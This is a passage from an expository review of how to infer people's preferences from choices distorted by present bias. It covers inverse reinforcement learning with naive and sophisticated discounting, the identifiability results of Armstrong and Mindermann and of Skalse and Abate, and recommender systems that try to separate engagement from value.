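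Holton gives a special role to resolutions, which are intentions people form to withstand desires they expect to have. He defines weakness of will as abandoning a resolution too readily. Someone who takes the 100 dollars may therefore have been weak if they had resolved to wait for the 110, but not if they had merely preferred it in advance. This gives commitment devices more importance than Bernheim and Rangel's argument allows, because people who bind themselves may be creating a reason to persist as well as revealing a preference. But a person can have good grounds to reconsider. Schelling imagines someone who has arranged to pay a penalty for smoking and then learns that they are terminally ill and may as well smoke.

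Over longer periods, it becomes less clear that the planner and the later self share interests. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character, and that this weakens over time. A boy who starts smoking may have so little connection with the man who will suffer for it that caring less about him isn't irrational. Parfit thought it could still be morally wrong, much as it is wrong to harm someone else. That moral objection applies whether or not the boy endorses prudence. But if the later self is like another person, a young planner also has less right to bind an older self whose values have changed. The connection hardly weakens over a single day, so Parfit's argument doesn't justify taking the 100 dollars.

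Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that people decide by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. Suppose 100 dollars is worth the same to every self. On the same scale, the person values the later payment at 65.3 on day 30 and at 108.9 on each earlier day. If the selves on day 30 and the three days before it get equal weight, the average is 98 and the person should take the 100 dollars. Adding one more earlier day raises the average to 100.2, and they should wait. The answer depends on how many selves count and on the assumption that 100 dollars is worth the same to each of them. Schelling thought nobody could make that kind of comparison.

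## Inferring preferences by modelling the bias

An observer who accepts the long-run criterion still has to infer a person's long-run preferences, usually from choices affected by present bias. Suppose the smoker who smoked on 95 days out of 100 also made 100 choices a day in advance, and chose to abstain in 80 of them. Standard inverse reinforcement learning ignores the timing and pools the two sets of choices. Smoking then accounts for 115 of the 200 choices, so its fitted utility is still 0.3 higher than that of abstaining.

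A learner whose behavioural model includes present bias draws a different conclusion from the same choices. Suppose a cigarette brings an immediate pleasure p and a later harm h, with β at one half and δ at 1. On the day, the smoker weighs p against half of h, so the 95 cigarettes imply that p − 0.5h is about 2.94. A day ahead, β halves both, so the 80 abstentions imply that 0.5 × (p − h) is about −1.39. The two equations give a pleasure of 8.66 and a harm of 11.43, which puts abstaining ahead by 2.77. The lapses now help to measure the strength of the immediate temptation. Any other β between 0 and 1 would also put abstaining ahead, though by a different amount.

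### A model of someone who lapses

Evans and colleagues gave an early statement of this method. Their version handles sequences of moves and people who may be misinformed, and it estimates the strength of the bias along with the preferences. As in the standard method, the probability that the person chooses action a in situation s is proportional to

e^(α × EU(a; s, d)).

The difference lies in the expected utility EU, which is now

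EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the average of EU(a′; s′, d + 1),

where s′ and a′ are the next situation and the next action. The delay d counts how many steps ahead of the present the person is imagining, and k sets how steeply they discount. When the person actually acts, d is 0.

Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they simulate their next choice, a′. A naive agent simulates it at delay d + 1, as if their later self would still discount from today's standpoint. A sophisticated agent simulates it at delay 0, because their later self will treat that moment as the present.

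The learner then infers from the observed actions what kind of person took them. Each possible person is defined by their utilities, beliefs about the world, discount rate k, noise level α and type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated). By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible person given the observed actions is proportional to the probability that such a person would act that way, multiplied by that person's prior probability. Evans and colleagues used uniform priors over a bounded range for each component.

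### Donuts on the way to the café

Their main example concerns people looking for lunch in a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. Alice sets off along the shortest route to the café but goes into the second donut shop on the way. If she had simply wanted donuts, she could have gone to the first shop, which was nearer. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut shops and eats at the café.

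Suppose the first donut shop is three steps from the start, on neither route to the café. The direct route passes the second shop after four steps and reaches the café after six, while the long route takes eight. A donut is worth 10, k is 1, and nobody makes random mistakes. If the café is worth 24, its discounted value at the start is 24/7, or 3.4, by the direct route, compared with 10/4, or 2.5, for the nearer donut. Alice, who is naive, expects to still prefer the café when she reaches the second shop, because from the start she values the café at 24/7 and the donut there at 10/5. At the door, however, the donut is worth 10 and the café, two steps further on, is worth 24/3, or 8, so she buys the donut. Beth, who is sophisticated, foresees that she would do the same and takes the long route, which at 24/9, or 2.7, still beats the nearer donut.

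| Value of the café | No discounting | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Direct route to the café | First donut shop | First donut shop |
| 24 | Direct route to the café | Direct route, then the second donut shop | Long route to the café |
| 40 | Direct route to the café | Direct route to the café | Direct route to the café |

Alice's lapse and Beth's detour therefore both suggest that they value the café more than the donut, but not overwhelmingly. With these numbers, Alice's behaviour implies a café value between 17.5 and 30, and Beth's between 22.5 and 30. The estimates of utility and discounting depend on each other, so the learner has to make them together. If k were 2, for example, Beth's detour would fit any café value from about 24 to 50, because a steeper discounter can be tempted away from a better lunch.

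Other explanations remain possible. Either woman may just be erratic. If Beth's route leads past a closed noodle shop, she may have set out for noodles not knowing it was closed. The learner gives this explanation weight only in combination with a high value for noodles, because someone who didn't want noodles would have had no reason to go that way.

In a further test, one person ate donuts on two occasions and took the long route to the café on a third. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, which is not much better than even. The probability rises if the model starts with a low prior probability of very erratic behaviour. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the detour as noise, so its predictions of what the person would do next were vague.

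### What human judges inferred

Evans and colleagues had no true preferences to check these answers against, so they compared the answers with the judgements of people shown the same maps. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's route, after two episodes that suggested a preference for the café, and rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation got the highest ratings for Alice's route, and avoiding temptation got the highest for Beth's.

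The second experiment left out the earlier episodes and didn't tell people whether the walker was well informed. Thirty-one people explained a version of Alice's route in their own words, and 40 explained a version of Beth's. Their three most common kinds of explanation were also the three with the highest probability under the model. People cited false beliefs and simple tastes, such as liking the second donut shop better, more often than temptation. The model also assigned these explanations a higher probability, because temptation produces these routes only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, as they do in the table above.

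In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches and judged which food the person preferred. Evans and colleagues report that 54% chose the café, close to the model's 0.59. But that is 27 people, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The first two experiments are better evidence that people explain such behaviour by temptation as well as by taste.

### Why a bias can be informative

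In the table, the person who doesn't discount takes the same route in every row, so their choices show that the café is worth more than a donut, but not how much more. The naive and sophisticated agents behave differently in each row, so a learner who knows their bias can narrow down the value. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that in some problems a perfectly rational agent's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while some irrational agent's behaviour reveals it completely.

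They also simulated eight kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, hyperbolic discounting and over-optimism. In small random problems, seven of the eight biases, at some strength, made behaviour more informative to the learner than perfect rationality did.

A driving simulation gives a more realistic case. The driver had to merge into traffic and had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much they favoured speed. A learner that hasn't seen any driving gives each reward a probability of one quarter, giving a log loss (a penalty for assigning the truth a low probability) of 1.386. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward, and watching them reduced the loss only to 1.383. Drivers who planned three steps ahead overtook by leaving the road if their reward favoured speed enough, and otherwise merged. Watching them reduced the loss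 to 0.690, about as much as ruling out two of the four rewards.

This benefit depends on how the learner models the bias. When the learner treated a biased agent as rational apart from random noise, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. For example, a short-sighted agent may walk to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for it to consider. A learner that assumes the agent considered both will conclude that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. In many cases, though, the learner did much better than when it assumed rationality if it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness helped. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) also gives grounds for optimism about small errors, based on experiments and a bound on the damage they can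 do.

All of these agents were simulated because, as Chan and colleagues explain, testing the method on people would require knowing what those people really want. Finding that out would already require assumptions about how people's biases affect what they do and say.

### Learning the bias from data

Programmers may not know which bias a person has. For example, a graduate student might start a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and miss the deadline after several late nights because they underestimated the work. A learner that can only explain this by hyperbolic discounting may infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) uses this example to motivate an alternative, in which a neural network learns how a person plans.

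The network can't do this from behaviour alone, since any action could reflect either an unusual desire or an unusual way of planning. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the person plans the same way across similar tasks. In one version of their method, they also assume that the person's rewards are known for some tasks. The network learns from those tasks how rewards lead to actions, and the program then searches for the rewards that would explain the person's actions in other tasks. In the other version, they instead assume that the person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate an optimal planner, and the program then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

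They tested both versions on simulated agents in small mazes. The table shows how much of the available reward a perfect planner would obtain by pursuing the inferred rewards. For the last column, they replaced the neural network with an exact calculation that assumes near-optimal behaviour.

| Agent | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes noisily optimal | Network learns from known rewards | Network learns, starting from optimal | Exact planner, no bias |
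|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| Sophisticated | 88% | 77% | 92% | 88% | 97% |
| Naive, with noise | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
| Sophisticated, with noise | 52% | 75% | 99% | 77% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the bias helps, but that the loss from the network's imprecise planning outweighs the gain. With an optimal agent, the exact planner recovered 98% of the reward and the network trained on known rewards recovered 87%. The exact planner also did better with the naive and sophisticated agents without noise. With the noisy versions, the network did better, and the exact planner recovered less than half the reward.

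Another of their results suggests that predictive accuracy is a poor way to judge such methods. When the network learned the planner and rewards together without first imitating an optimal planner, it predicted 71% of a naive agent's actions in new mazes, compared with 62% when it did the imitation first. But the rewards it inferred without that step recovered only 3% of the available reward, compared with 88% with it.

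The technical difficulty has since shrunk. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a separate model of planning. On the same kind of maze, it recovered nearly all the reward for every type of agent. In a simulated robotics task, an arm gestured towards the place where an object should go but never moved the object, and the network still inferred the right place. They prove that with enough data the method does as well as the behaviour allows, provided that the training examples come from the same kind of behaviour.

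However, the method needs thousands of examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards. A simulator can supply these, but for smokers somebody would have to decide whether to label each record "wants to smoke" or "wants to quit". The network would then learn that person's view of lapses.

### Human data and language models

Recent studies have applied joint inference to real people, mostly modelling limits on planning or attention rather than temptation. Jacob et al. (2024), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate both a person's goals and how much computation they can do. Their models predict routes, utterances and chess moves at least as well as models that assume noisy rationality.

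In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let a person's foresight vary from moment to moment. They train several planners that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps, and estimate which planner best matches the person in each situation. This raised the share of correctly predicted actions from 55% to 65% for 52 people crossing a simulated road, and from 63% to 72% for 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The estimated planning depth also correlated with participants' anxiety and impulsivity, which suggests that it measures something real about them. But the inferred reward was consistent with the standard method's, so in these tasks the better model of planning mainly improved the predictions.

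Some biases are hard to detect because people compensate for them when it matters. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who tended to overlook certain objects. Using the drivers' routes, they estimated a tendency to overlook traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to overlook parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers paid attention to the cars despite the bias.

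Language models can supply a long list of possible explanations that nobody has to write by hand, which the café model lacked. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had GPT-4o propose 20 hypotheses about a person's tastes and estimate how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. A program then applied Bayes' rule. In one test, the person walked towards a Japanese restaurant, found it closed and went back to a Chinese one. The combined method assigned a 48% probability to the hypothesis that the person liked Japanese food best and Chinese second, while GPT-4o assigned it 1% when asked directly.

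In another version the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, which is closer to a reversal. Gelpí and colleagues counted three explanations as good: the person chose at random, the choice depended on their plans after lunch, or they weren't picky and took the convenient option. None of these involves temptation. This kind of learner can infer a lapse only if the language model proposes one as a hypothesis.

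Language models may not propose biases often enough when explaining people's choices. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, found that models including GPT-4o expected people to choose more rationally than they do. When the models inferred preferences from other people's choices, their inferences were close to those of human judges, who also tend to assume that others are rational. This is a reason to be cautious about using human judges as the standard, as Evans and colleagues did.

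In the training of chat assistants, a simpler correction is to assume less rationality where a bias is likely. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts the assumed rationality for each piece of feedback. For paired ratings, it multiplies the difference in scores by a smaller α, so that a suspect rating has less influence. This can reduce the weight given to the rating from the student who preferred the finished essay on the night, but unlike a model of present bias, it can't infer from that rating what the student would rather have had.

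A learner could also show people its conclusions. *From Weights to Words* (2026) develops ways to express a preference model's inferences in ordinary language and let people edit them. Someone in Alice's position could then confirm that she was tempted, or explain that she had changed her mind about lunch.

### Which part counts as the preference

The equations for Alice contain a utility for each restaurant and a rule that shrinks it with delay. Evans and colleagues call the utility her preference and the rule her bias. But at the door of the donut shop, she ranked the donut above the café, by 10 to 8. A theorist who trusted that ranking could call it her preference and say that her mistake was failing to foresee it when she set out. The equations would predict the same route either way, so her route can't show which description is right.

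This difficulty is separate from the one Skalse and Abate study, in which several rewards fit the same behaviour even after the programmer has fixed the discounting rule. More data might narrow the range of values for the café, but it wouldn't show that discounting is an error, a point on which economists and philosophers disagree. Calling discounting a "bias" doesn't settle the matter either. The Alignment Forum post *What are biases anyway* points out that the word can refer to many different kinds of mathematical object, so a programmer can't recognise a bias by its form.

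The smoker's record has the same ambiguity. The fitted values are 8.66 for the pleasure of smoking and 11.43 for the harm. Abstaining comes out ahead by 2.77 if the programmer counts the harm in full, but smoking comes out ahead by 2.94 if the programmer gives the harm only the weight the smoker gives it when the packet is open.

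## When behaviour cannot identify the preference

The smoker's record fits two accounts because a programmer can count discounting either as part of the preference or as a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general and much more severe than in this case. They divide a person into a reward and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward into actions. Even if an observer knows what the person would do in every situation, any reward fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward is.

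### One lapse, five explanations

Suppose a smoker decides on Sunday not to smoke on Monday, but smokes anyway. Present bias can explain this if a cigarette brings an immediate pleasure of 8 and a later harm of 10, with β at one half and δ at 1. The smoker then values Monday's cigarette at 4 − 5 = −1 on Sunday and 8 − 5 = 3 on Monday. The table compares this explanation with four others, built using Armstrong and Mindermann's methods.

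| Reward | Planner | What the smoker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure of 8 now, harm of 10 later | Picks the best option, with β at one half | To abstain |
| 1 for deciding to abstain on Sunday, 1 for smoking on Monday | Picks the highest immediate reward | Exactly what they did |
| −1 for each of those two actions | Picks the lowest immediate reward | The opposite of what they did, both times |
| 0 for everything | Acts this way whatever the reward | Nothing |
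| Displeasure of 8 now, benefit of 10 later | Picks the worst option, with β at one half | To smoke |

In the last row, the cigarette is worth −4 + 5 = 1 on Sunday and −8 + 5 = −3 on Monday, and the planner chooses the worse option each time. All five explanations fit both choices, and the same constructions work for a record of any length, so watching the smoker for longer doesn't solve the problem. Yet a friend who accepted the first explanation would hide the cigarettes, while one who accepted the last would hand them over. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a program with no further assumptions has no safe option, because whatever it does, some reward makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

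### Why simplicity does not help

Preferring simpler explanations, as scientists often do, doesn't rule out the last three rows, even though most people would dismiss them as contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair of reward and planner. Any pair that fits the behaviour is enough to reproduce it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The second, third and fourth rows come close to this minimum, because a program can construct each of them from the behaviour with a few extra instructions. The fifth row needs little more than two minus signs added to the first, so a preference for short programs can't separate a person's reward from its exact opposite.

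They also argue that the intended explanation is more complex than the contrived ones. It would have to specify the strength of every bias in every setting, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate and for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a bias, although people from different cultures disagree about this and individuals change their minds. This is a conjecture, but a reward and its opposite would be nearly equal in complexity even if it were false. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

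People nevertheless routinely attribute preferences to each other, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions that they can't have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Evans and colleagues' café model contains such assumptions. It covers only people who tend to choose what they value, which excludes the last three rows. It also gives each restaurant the same value whether the person is planning lunch or standing at the door, which excludes the second row.

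Knowing how someone reached a decision might also help identify their preference. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls with a strong hand. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her call fits both preferences, though they are exact opposites. An observer could tell which she had by seeing whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from his manner, but would first need to know what the steps in her thinking represent.

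### Ambiguity when the planner is known

Skalse and Abate study the case where the observer knows the planner, including the exact discount function. They use noisy versions of the resolute, naive and sophisticated agents. In each situation, the agent scores every action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of what the agent expects to happen afterwards. It then chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(α × score), as in the standard model.

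This formula depends only on the differences between scores. Someone who values tea at 3 and coffee at 1 chooses tea exactly as often as someone who values them at 13 and 11. The choices therefore determine the difference between the two values, but not the values themselves. More generally, behaviour determines a reward up to a class of transformations if two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when some transformation in the class turns one into the other. For the noisy naive and sophisticated agents, Skalse and Abate prove that the class contains every change to the reward that shifts all the scores within a situation by the same amount, which can differ between situations. They have no equally exact result for the resolute agent, whose scores also depend on the date.

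Adding 10 to both drinks is harmless, but some of these transformations aren't. Skalse and Abate's central result applies to environments in which every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, provided the agent's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one situation before the end. Nearly all such environments meet this condition. The first-step discount ratio is the weight on a reward one step away, divided by the weight on an immediate reward. If the agent's ratio differs from that of the exponential rule an observer wants to use to judge what is best, then for every reward there is another that has a different best policy under the observer's rule but produces identical behaviour, so even unlimited behavioural data can't distinguish the two.

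A quasi-hyperbolic agent has a ratio of βδ, whereas the long-run criterion uses δ. The result therefore applies whenever β differs from 1, which is also the only case where the long-run criterion changes anything.

### Two people at the same gym

The gym example shows how this happens. The second reward in the table adds 14 for buying a membership and subtracts 28 from each of the two things a member can do next.

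| | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 13 |
| Exercising | −16 | −44 |
| Going home as a member | 0 | −28 |
| Later benefit of exercise | 30 | 30 |
| Going home without joining | 0 | 0 |
| Joining and exercising, as valued by the buyer | 1 | 1 |
| Joining and going home, as valued by the buyer | −1 | −1 |
| Exercising instead of going home, as valued on arrival | −1 | −1 |
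| Joining and exercising, without discounting | 13 | −1 |

The agent discounts hyperbolically and gives half weight to the next period, so a gain of 14 now cancels a loss of 28 later. When the next period arrives, both options are worse by 28, so the difference between them stays the same. Each of the three kinds of agent therefore behaves the same way under either reward, at any level of noise. Without discounting, the gain no longer cancels the loss. An adviser who ignored discounting would recommend joining and exercising to someone with the first reward. Someone with the second reward should not join, because they enjoy signing up but find membership a burden whatever they do.

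A milder bias makes the second reward more extreme. With a β of 0.83 and a δ of 1, a later loss of only about 1.2x cancels a gain of x for buying, so x must exceed 63 to reverse the adviser's recommendation. An observer with good reason to rule out such large rewards could still give the right advice.

For discount functions that agree about the first step but differ later, Skalse and Abate prove only that the problem arises in some environments.

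### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem concerns behaviour in a single environment, and a second environment can distinguish the two gym-goers. Suppose members have to wait an extra period before the gym opens. A sophisticated agent still expects to go home on arrival. With the first reward, joining is worth −1, so they don't join. With the second, it is worth 13 − 28/3, or about 3.7, so they do. This assumes the delay doesn't change the rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Haoyang Cao and colleagues with proving in 2021 that combining environments reduces the ambiguity for one kind of noisy agent that discounts exponentially. Extra environments don't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because their contrived pairs fit the person's behaviour in every environment.

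Demand for commitment is of limited use here. Before buying, a sophisticated agent would pay up to 1 for a guarantee that they exercise, whichever reward applies. Even if the agent chose a commitment with perfect care, without the mistakes that affected the gym contracts, an observer could not tell from that choice which person they were dealing with. The observer might be able to tell if the commitment were offered with different delays.

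The observer could also ask each person whether joining and exercising would be worthwhile if every period counted equally. One would honestly answer yes and the other no. To use these answers, the observer needs a second behavioural model of how people's statements depend on their preferences, and that model can be wrong too. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

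### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No observer knows a real person's planner exactly, so it matters how much harm a small error does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* gives both a pessimistic and an optimistic result. In the pessimistic example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a reward parameter determines whether high or low numbers are better for them. This person is better off with low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny range near 1. The observer's model of the person is wrong only in that range, so on average it is almost perfect. But if the observer sees only a choice of 1, they infer that the person benefits from high numbers.

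The optimistic result excludes such cases. It assumes that a single reward fits best and that the probability of each action responds smoothly to the reward. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Under these assumptions, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the average error in the predicted behaviour. Experiments with simulated biases followed this pattern, as did one using a model of how ten people landed a simulated spacecraft. But in each experiment the learner had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the experiments did not test whether it would confuse a reward for joining with a penalty for being a member.

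The problem is worse when rewards are unrestricted. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can produce a reward that ranks policies almost as if it were unrelated to the true one. For example, suppose an action gives a person a reward of 1 now and nothing later, and the person's true discount factor is 0.90. An observer who assumes 0.91 could equally well infer a loss of 199 now and a gain of 219.8 one period later, because 0.91 × 219.8 is about 200 and the net value is still about 1. At the true discount factor, the inferred reward values the action at about −1.2, so a program that relied on it would advise against something the person wants.

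The same paper proves that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can completely reverse the inferred ranking. Such a reversal may matter little, because the paper's measure ignores the strength of preferences. In the standard model, for example, someone who smokes on 50.5% of days and someone who smokes on 49.5% have opposite but very weak preferences. Skalse and Abate also acknowledge that their results describe the worst case, which an observer might avoid by considering fewer possible rewards, provided that the true one is still among them.

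Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong noise level in the standard model doesn't change the ranking of policies. For the smoker who smoked on 95 days out of 100, doubling α halves the inferred gap in utility from 2.9 to about 1.5, but smoking still has the higher utility. Errors about which options the person had can do much more harm. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who couldn't properly assess the cheaper of two packages. A robot that doesn't account for this concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot takes the person's feedback as strong evidence for the opposite of what they want.

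### When economists can identify present bias

Economists meet a similar problem when they estimate β and δ from the dates on which people finish tasks. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider a person who can complete a task on any day before a deadline. The net benefit of completing it varies randomly from day to day, always with the same probabilities, and the analyst sees only when the person finishes. Under these assumptions, people who haven't yet finished become more likely to do so as the deadline approaches. Heidhues and Strack prove that, with suitable probabilities for the benefits, any β and δ can explain any pattern of this kind, whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive, so the pattern alone doesn't show that people are procrastinating.

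Suppose people must file a form today or tomorrow, and 40% file today. They know today's cost but not tomorrow's, and δ is 1.

- Without present bias, the cost might be 1 on 40% of days and 2 on the rest. The average is 1.6, so people file today if the cost is 1 and sensibly wait if it is 2.
- With a β of one half, the cost might be 1 on 40% of days, 2 on 30% and 6 on 30%. The average is 2.8, which counts for only 1.4 today, so people again file only if the cost is 1. By the long-run criterion, those who wait when the cost is 2 are making a mistake.

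The filing dates are the same whether half of the delays are mistakes or none are, so an official deciding whether to bring the deadline forward cannot use them to determine which is true.

Knowing the size of some costs solves this problem. Suppose a person finds 10 minutes of dull work today as bad as 12 minutes tomorrow, and 12 minutes tomorrow as bad as 12.1 minutes the day after. If every minute is equally unpleasant, βδ is 10/12 and δ is 12/12.1, so β is about 0.84. The effort experiments rely on similar comparisons, as do Strack and Taubinsky's conditions, under which people state how much pay they would need. Researchers can test the assumptions behind such estimates, for example by measuring whether people are more tired on some days than others, or by repeating the comparison on other dates.

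Other assumptions give a definite answer but make no testable predictions. If a programmer excludes planners that pick the worst option, no future choice can show that this was an error, because the reversed reward predicts the same choices. No choice can test the decision to call β a bias either, as Alice's route to lunch showed. A programmer who sets β to 1 in the final calculation, or trains a network on records that somebody has labelled as lapses, still makes that decision, but where users are unlikely to notice it.

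## Recommender systems that separate engagement from value

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, posts or articles to show someone, usually treat engagement as a sign of what the person wants. In April 2023, for example, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). But many users regret the time they spend on such platforms.

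Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that the problem would remain even if a platform cared only about making users happy, so platforms' interest in advertising revenue cannot be the whole explanation. They compare a well-meaning platform to a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away.

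### A session on a well-meaning platform

Kleinberg and colleagues divide the user into an impulsive system and a reflective system, much as dual-self models do. The user consumes items one after another. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective system until that system has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Each item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive system, and the user then moves on to the next one automatically, even if the reflective system has had enough. They call p the content's moreishness.

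A session has two phases. While the reflective system wants more, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Impulse makes no difference yet, because the user would continue anyway. Once the reflective system has had enough, each further item costs W and brings nothing. The user gets through p/(1 − p) of these on average before an item fails to appeal to the impulsive system. Adding the phases together gives

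welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The reflective system decides whether to open the app, anticipating both phases. A visit is worthwhile only if the gain from the first phase at least equals the expected loss from the second.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The user wants 5 items on average and gains 10 from them. The table shows what happens as the platform increases only the moreishness of its content.

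| p | Unwanted items per visit | Session length | Welfare from a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 11.5 | None, the user stays away | −1.5 |

If a platform measures only session length, its results improve steadily until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p can vary, the value of p that maximises session length (here, 10/11) always leaves the user with zero welfare.

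The user quits only because they correctly predict how a visit will go. Suppose p is 0.95 but the user believes it is 0.5. They expect to see 6 items and gain 9, so they open the app, but they see 24 items on average and lose 9. A naive user like this would not quit, so the platform would not even get the warning of a lost customer.

The platform can't tell from session length which kind of change it has made. Raising p from 0 to 0.8 lengthens the session from 5 items to 9 and lowers welfare from 10 to 6. Raising q from 0.8 to 8/9, with p still at 0, also lengthens the session to 9 items but raises welfare to 18. Engagement can be a misleading measure of value even without any impulse. One good instructional video worth 5 gives a net gain of 4, while a padded series of five videos, each worth 1.5, gives a net gain of 2.5.

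People may value moreish content more on reflection, so it isn't always bad. If each item is worth 3 + p, where p measures how moreish the content is, welfare rises with p to a peak of about 11.5 at p = 0.55 and then falls. A platform that maximises engagement would raise p to about 0.94, where welfare is again zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out which situation a platform is in. If satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. The platform could then add reminders to take a break. Suppose one item in ten is a reminder that has no value or appeal and doesn't satisfy the wish for content. In the model, mixing items averages their parameters, so a feed's p falls from 0.9 to 0.81, while its q becomes 0.82 and its v becomes 2.7. Sessions shorten from 14 items to about 10, and welfare rises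 from 1 to about 5. On a feed with a p of 0, the same reminders would lower welfare from 10 to 9.4.

All these calculations assume, as dual-self models generally do, that the reflective system's preferences are the user's real ones.

### Learning from return visits

The reflective system decides whether to visit, so visits may reveal more about value than behaviour during them does. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) similarly suggests that algorithms using behaviour over a longer period could better reflect what people think they should do.

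Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, turn this idea into a method. They assume that every session makes the user more likely to return for two reasons. The effect of impulse fades quickly, while the effect of having got something useful fades slowly. At time t after a session, the two effects add

a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t)

to the rate at which the user returns. Here a₁ and a₂ are the expected numbers of extra visits that the session triggers through impulse and usefulness, and b₁ and b₂ are the speeds at which the effects fade. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are both 0.25, b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 1. Immediately after the session, impulse adds 1 to the rate and usefulness adds 0.25. One unit of time later, impulse adds only 0.02 and usefulness adds 0.09. An immediate return is therefore more likely to be impulsive, and a later one is more likely to reflect value.

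Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data would separate the two effects if they fade at different speeds, the user has seen sufficiently varied content, and what the platform shows does not depend on when the user visited before. The last condition is hard to meet for a feed that reacts to recent behaviour.

They tested the method only on simulated users. It recovered the users' tastes well when the effects faded at clearly different speeds, but very badly when the speeds were equal. It also needed a lot of data. One experiment used about a million sessions from a single simulated user, though a platform could combine records from similar people.

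Even a perfect separation would only distinguish a fast effect from a slow one. Calling the slow effect "utility" adds an assumption that would be false for a smoker who has kept returning to cigarettes for twenty years. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction. They expect the method to be right on average because earlier studies found that people tend to stay with services they find useful.

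### Temptation in clicks and in ratings

A platform can also ask users to rate what they have consumed. Anwar and colleagues assume that ratings are not a pure measure of value either. In their model, an item's value to the user is its enrichment, and both choices and ratings combine enrichment with temptation:

choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

rating score = f × enrichment + (1 − f) × temptation.

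The user picks the option with the highest choice score, and a higher rating score never leads to a lower rating. The key assumption is that f is greater than c, because people supposedly think more carefully when rating something than when choosing it.

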